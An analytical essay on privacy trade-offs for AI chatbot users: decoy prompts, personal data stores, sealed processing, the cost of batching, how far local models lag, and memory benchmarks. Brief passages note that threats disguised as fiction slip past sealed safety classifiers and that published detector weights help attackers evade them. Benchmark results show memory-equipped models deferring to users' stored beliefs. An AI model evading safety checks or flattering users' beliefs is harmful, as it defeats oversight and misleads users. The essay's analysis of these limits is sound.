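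Tests of these methods used real prompts from WildChat, a public collection, and measured privacy by how well a profiler could assign people to the categories that advertisers use. Removing names and similar identifiers was not enough, since the profiler still recovered an average of 1.93 labels per prompt. Adding noise gave 45.3% more privacy than removing or generalising details.

Yang and Iqbal then had a language model develop rules for choosing a method for each detail. These rules gave 1.4 times as much privacy as rules written by hand or simple instructions to a model, and 3.3 times as much for each unit of usefulness lost. The complete system, PromptPET, matched the best trade-off that any single method could achieve, so the more elaborate approach may matter less than adding noise. The scores are also relative, so they do not show how much the woman would still reveal.

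PromptPET handles each prompt separately. If a user asked about her medicine, sertraline, ten times, it would appear in every question while the decoy drugs changed, and the operator could easily work out which drug was real. Her software could repeat the same decoys, but an assistant with a memory might then record that she takes three drugs and give her worse advice later.

### Keeping the history with the user

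Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has long promoted personal data stores, in which people keep their own records and decide which services may read them. Such a store could hold the assistant chats and memories that OpenAI now keeps. In September, the woman could let the assistant see her lease but not her prescription. She could also take her history to a rival without asking the old operator to export it.

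A store like this protects records while nobody is using them. It would leave no central archive of everyone's chats for a thief to copy or the police to search by topic, much as Google could no longer answer geofence warrants after moving location records to people's devices. But an ordinary cloud assistant has to receive the lease to give advice about it, and the operator can then log it. If the woman later withdraws permission, the assistant can't fetch the lease again, but the operator may still have a copy.

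A store is therefore much more useful when combined with sealed processing. Incognito Chat already combines them within a single conversation, since the phone holds the history and sends it again with each question. The same method could in principle work with a longer history. Christakis and Swire consider the loss of memory between sessions a significant drawback for users, and point out that people could presumably save their sessions on their own devices. The woman would then have to protect the file herself. Her husband might open it on an unlocked phone, and his lawyer could demand it from her in the divorce.

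### What an operator cannot prevent if it cannot read

A company that never had a readable copy of a conversation can't volunteer it to the police, produce it in court or lose it to a thief. It also can't notice that a user is planning an attack or considering suicide. OpenAI's referrals to the police, for example, depend on human reviewers, who would be unable to read the conversations.

The operator can still put checks inside the sealed system. Christakis and Swire describe two kinds at Meta. The model is trained to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to direct suicidal users to help. Separate classifiers examine the prompts and replies and can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. Repeated attempts to get round the safeguards lead to a temporary block. Meta never learns that any of this has happened. It also tries to hide how much data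 passes to the classifiers, because the amount might reveal their result. Google's system also checks replies inside protected hardware.

These checks control what the assistant says much better than what the user does next. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb may prevent harm, but a user who describes a grudge and already owns a gun needs no instructions. Like other classifiers, sealed ones will miss threats disguised as fiction. They also can't detect that someone has grown angrier over several weeks, because the system keeps nothing from earlier sessions. The assistant may give a suicidal user a helpline number, but nobody will contact him if he doesn't call it.

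Supporters of encryption reply that the police have many other sources of evidence, including location records, online backups and facial recognition. This is a good argument about investigations that have already begun, but it is weaker when nobody suspects the person, because the police would have no reason to check those sources and he may have told only the chatbot. However, an operator that can read conversations does not always prevent harm, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. Someone determined to avoid monitoring can also download a model such as Llama 3.3 and use it without an operator watching.

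Engineers could program the sealed software to release a conversation when a classifier detected an imminent threat. The operator would receive some real warnings, along with many false alarms from people writing fiction or venting about a spouse. A government might also press the company to widen the criteria, for example from planned murders to planned protests.

WhatsApp's new scam detector runs entirely on the user's phone. Meta (2026) lists every version in a public ledger before releasing it, and publishes the weights so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams. The company also says it cannot send a special version to one person. The same measures would help outsiders notice if a threat detector began looking for something else. But publishing the weights would also help attackers learn how to evade it, and a false report to the police would harm a user far more than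 a false scam warning.

Sealed processing also changes how courts can hold the company responsible. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, so a company that monitors conversations carefully creates evidence against itself. A company that can't read them doesn't create that evidence, although plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a sealed mode that saved nothing, the families would have had no company records of what ChatGPT told her. Christakis and Swire conclude that courts and regulators would have to focus on how the company designed its safeguards.

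The best argument that chatbots differ from encrypted messaging is that the operator supplies one of the participants. WhatsApp carries what two people write to each other, but in a sealed chat with Meta's AI, Meta cannot inspect what its own product says. A user can report an exchange, which sends that part to Meta in readable form, but someone whose delusion the assistant has encouraged is unlikely to do so. Researchers can test the assistant with invented conversations, which would show how it can go wrong but not how often it does so with real users.

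Incognito Chat accepts only text, so it avoids one of the hardest problems for now: nobody can use it to send or create abusive images of children. If Meta adds pictures, it will have to decide whether checks inside the sealed system should report such images to anyone. Until then, there is a strong case for the sealed mode for questions like the one about sertraline, which thousands of people have good reason to ask in private and no reviewer needs to read.

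## What shared infrastructure saves and what privacy protections cost

Sealed processing hides a user's question from Meta, but the model still answers it on Meta's machines, which also handle many other people's questions. Most of a centralised platform's savings come from sharing machines. Keeping a readable archive of everyone's conversations is a separate decision with different benefits. The two are easy to confuse because the same company usually does both.

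### Why serving many people together is cheap

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through all of the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.5 terabytes (3,500 gigabytes) a second:

3,500 / 70 = 50 passes per second

A person who has the chip to herself gets one token from each pass, or 50 a second. If 64 people ask questions at once, the chip can read each part of the weights once and use it for all 64 answers before moving on. Everyone still gets 50 tokens a second, and the chip produces

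64 × 50 = 3,200 tokens per second

A shared AI platform can process many people's requests together on one chip, which engineers call batching. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, a million tokens cost about $11 if one person uses the chip and 17 cents if 64 people share it.

The saving stops growing once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. In Erdil's simplest model, the time for one pass is the longer of these two:

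Reading time = size of the weights / reading speed

Arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × number of users / operations per second

If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and the chip does 2,000 trillion operations a second, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic for 64 users takes about 4.5 milliseconds. The two times are equal at about 286 users. Beyond that, each extra user slows everyone down and the cost per token stops falling.

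In practice, memory may run out first. The chip also has to store and read each person's conversation, and *PAPI* (2025) explains that batching does not reduce this work. If each conversation uses 0.1 gigabytes, 64 of them add 6.4 gigabytes to the data read in every pass and cut the total to about 2,900 tokens a second. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory would be full at 100 conversations. An assistant that loads a long history into every answer therefore costs more to run, and each chip can serve fewer people at once.

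A single user would probably get fewer than 50 tokens a second. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran a model with about 7 billion weights for one user on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The chip read from memory at only 27% of its maximum speed, partly because of the delay in sending it instructions. A much slower chip reached 81% of its own maximum, so serving one person leaves a larger share of an expensive chip's capacity unused than of a cheaper one's.

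A phone serves only its owner. An ordinary computer processor reads memory at about 50 gigabytes a second, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). A phone with similar memory could run a 2-gigabyte model at up to 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The 70-gigabyte model would take 1.4 seconds per token, even if it fitted on the phone. The phone's hardware is also idle between questions, while a data centre can serve people in other time zones. But the owner has already paid for the phone, so an answer from a small model costs her little more than the electricity.

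### How far local models trail

The best model a person can run at home is usually several months behind the best one online. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

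A later comparison by Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Most of the largest downloadable models do not fit on a laptop, so the lag for laptop users is probably at least four months, and six months to a year still seems a reasonable estimate.

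Even so, local models have improved quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, in May 2024 and 47 two years later. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), two models that can run on a more ordinary MacBook scored 42 and 39, against 57 for the best models available. GPT-5, then eight months old, also scored 42 on its medium setting.

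These small models were much weaker on facts. On a test that penalises invented answers, they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. A small model has less room to store facts. It could probably answer a common question about sertraline and wine but would be less reliable on a rare drug. Searching the web would help, but it would show the internet provider which sites the user's computer visits.

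By August the gap in overall scores looked smaller. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported that this 27-billion-weight model matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind a downloadable model with 1.7 trillion weights. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20, against a median of 11 for downloadable models of similar size. Artificial Analysis seems to have rescaled the index since Willison wrote, so old and new scores are not comparable. The model also writes at great length to reach its answers. Artificial Analysis measured an average of nearly 29 minutes per test task, at 64 tokens a second.

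Many everyday questions do not need the best model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) put about a million single questions to more than 20 local models. They report that the models could answer 88.7% of the questions if the best local model were picked for each one, which nobody can do reliably in advance. Used alone, a model with 4 billion weights, small enough for a good phone, averaged 49.6% across four sets of questions. The best single model averaged 71.4%, but it needs about as much memory as the most expensive laptops have.

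The researchers also measured energy use. The same model gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on data-centre chips as on local ones. This understates the data centre's advantage, because they tested one question at a time, without batching. Even so, sending each question to the smallest model that could handle it saved 60–80% of the energy, computing and money compared with a cloud service that batched 16 questions. The full saving would require choosing the right model every time, but a system that did so 80% of the time kept about four-fifths of it. The cheapest arrangement may therefore be a mix of local and cloud models, with a phone or laptop answering the easy questions without sending them anywhere.

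### How much other people's data helps

A larger user base gives an operator more conversations to learn from, but each new one adds less. Suppose OpenAI wants to know what share of people prefer short answers. The margin of error in a random sample is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of people:

| People in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 percentage points |
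| 100,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.03 percentage points |

The last row requires 100 times as many people as the second, and the error it removes hardly matters. If just 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users volunteered their conversations, OpenAI would have 12 million people to learn from. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the company could correct for much of that difference when learning about common preferences.

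The benefit of more data falls much more slowly for rare cases. If one user in a million asks about a particular combination of medicines, a service with a million users receives the question about once, while ChatGPT might receive it 1,200 times. Differential privacy hides these rare cases, so it had almost no effect on the quality of Google's keyboard but made VaultGemma much worse at trivia.

The leading operators do not appear to have published a comparison between a model trained on users' chats and one trained without them. Anthropic offers a rough substitute, because it did not train on consumer chats by default before September 2025. In August of that year, its best model had a rating of 1,450 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and GPT-5 had 1,461, according to data compiled by Epoch AI. An 11-point difference means that people would prefer GPT-5 just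 under 52% of the time.

Anthropic evidently did not need to train on consumer chats by default to build one of the best models. Such chats may still be useful, since Anthropic had other data and might have done even better with the chats as well. The company changed its policy a month later, so it presumably expected to gain something.

### When memory improves an answer

Memory is the feature that most obviously rewards people for letting an operator keep their history, but it can also make answers worse.

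*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 questions, each preceded by about ten invented memories about a user. The model could answer 200 of the questions without using memories from another part of the user's life. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The last 100 required a memory. The table gives failure rates.

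| Failure | Median of 18 models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an irrelevant memory | 53% | 4% | 18% | 59.5% |
| Deferred to a stored belief | 97.8% | 59% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Missed some or all of a useful memory | 16.5% | 23% | 2% | 4% |

The first two rows greatly overstate how often these failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Newer models may also do better. But memory caused much of the problem, since failures to answer objectively fell substantially when the researchers switched it off.

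A filter passed on only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. At its strictest setting, it reduced the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, but it also raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Similar wording is a poor test of relevance. For example, the note about sertraline matters to a question about a birthday menu, even if the question doesn't mention alcohol or medicine.

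Results from real conversations are less extreme. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, drew facts about users from real chats and had five models write answers with and without them. Three human judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones, even though people had already selected the relevant facts. The judges were not the users, who might have valued details that meant nothing to a stranger. Still, people considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while the models picked 40–60%.

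The models also inferred too much from little evidence. One recorded that a user was learning French after a single request for a translation. In a small trial, a program that flagged doubtful facts for revision raised the share of facts that people accepted from 58% to above 90%. An operator could therefore improve its answers by storing fewer guesses, which would also help privacy. In the woman's case, an assistant drafting a reply to her landlord needs the lease but should leave out the sertraline.

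### What sealed processing costs

Protected hardware slows a model down because the machine has to encrypt data moving between its processor and its AI chips. The measured losses vary widely:

- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4–8% of output on the H100, shrinking as the system handled more or longer questions together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.
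- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured losses of about 15% and 17% on two models. People also waited 22% and 28% longer for an answer to begin.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, lost only 1–3% on the newer B200 with carefully tuned software, but 30–40% with standard software.

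The tuning reduces the number of separate instructions sent to the chip. In protected mode, each instruction took about 16 millionths of a second instead of 3.5, and a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step ran 2.4 times slower than normal. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions so the processor could send them all at once, the program ran only 4% slower.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai and have an interest in reporting a low figure, though they describe their method in detail and publish the unfavourable results too. They ran all their tests on one machine with eight chips, and a model spread over several machines might lose more performance. None of these figures includes the cost of outside relays and audits.

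With a 15% loss of output, an operator needs about 18% more hardware to serve the same number of people. That is a real expense for a company with more than a billion users, but it is far smaller than the 64-fold difference in the batching example. The protected machines in these tests still handled many questions at once, so sealing a server keeps most of the savings from sharing it. Computing on encrypted data would multiply the work by a million or more.

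### One large store or 100 million small ones

Suppose a company keeps the conversations of 100 million people in one place, with a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them. The expected loss is

0.01 × 100 million = 1 million people a year

If the same people keep their conversations on their own devices, and each device has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the expected number of people exposed is also 1 million a year. The woman's own risk is 1% either way.

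The worst year is much worse with a central store. If the devices fail independently, the number of people exposed each year will almost always be within about 3,000 of a million. The central store has a 1% chance each year of exposing everybody and otherwise exposes nobody, so the chance of at least one total breach in ten years is just under 10%. A thief with the whole archive could also search it by topic to choose whom to blackmail, which is much harder with scattered thefts.

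Better security could make the central store safer on average. A company can employ specialists around the clock and fix a flaw for everyone at once, while many people put off updating their phones. If this lowers the chance of a total breach to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 100,000 people a year, a tenth of the figure for devices, though the worst case is still 100 million.

These percentages are invented, and public records of breaches are too incomplete to provide real ones. Some operators, such as DeepSeek, have fallen well short of good security. Device breaches are not independent, because a flaw in a popular phone operating system could expose millions of phones at once. The likely intruder also depends on where the data is kept. The woman's husband is unlikely to be able to break into OpenAI, but he may know the code to her phone.

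A company can reduce the worst case without giving up central storage. It could divide the archive into 100 parts with separate keys and staff. If each part had an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, the expected number of people exposed would still be a million a year, and at least one part would be breached in about 63% of years. But a breach would usually expose a million people instead of 100 million. The company could also encrypt backups and leave the keys on users' devices, which would protect users who lose their phones without giving the company a readable copy.

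### Which gains depend on pooling

A platform can share machines among users without pooling their data in readable form. Batching processes many people's questions on the same chip at the same time, but the operator does not have to read the questions or keep them afterwards. A memory feature needs only one person's history, which can be stored on her phone and sent with each question. Platforms can even target ads using only the current chat, as OpenAI's European service shows, although using histories may make the ads more profitable.

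Learning from many people requires pooling their data in some form. Combined totals with noise added are enough for learning common preferences and usage statistics, but not for learning from rare cases. To learn from mistakes about rare medicines, for example, an operator would need users to report those conversations voluntarily or would have to pay experts to write similar ones.

Detecting abuse across accounts, as Anthropic does with Clio, is the benefit of shared infrastructure that is hardest to replace. A sealed service, whose operator cannot read conversations, can still check each one automatically, but it cannot easily detect that 300 accounts are requesting the same fake restaurant review. An operator could keep readable logs for a few days to look for such patterns and then erase them, which would preserve much of this benefit without accumulating a year of anyone's conversations.
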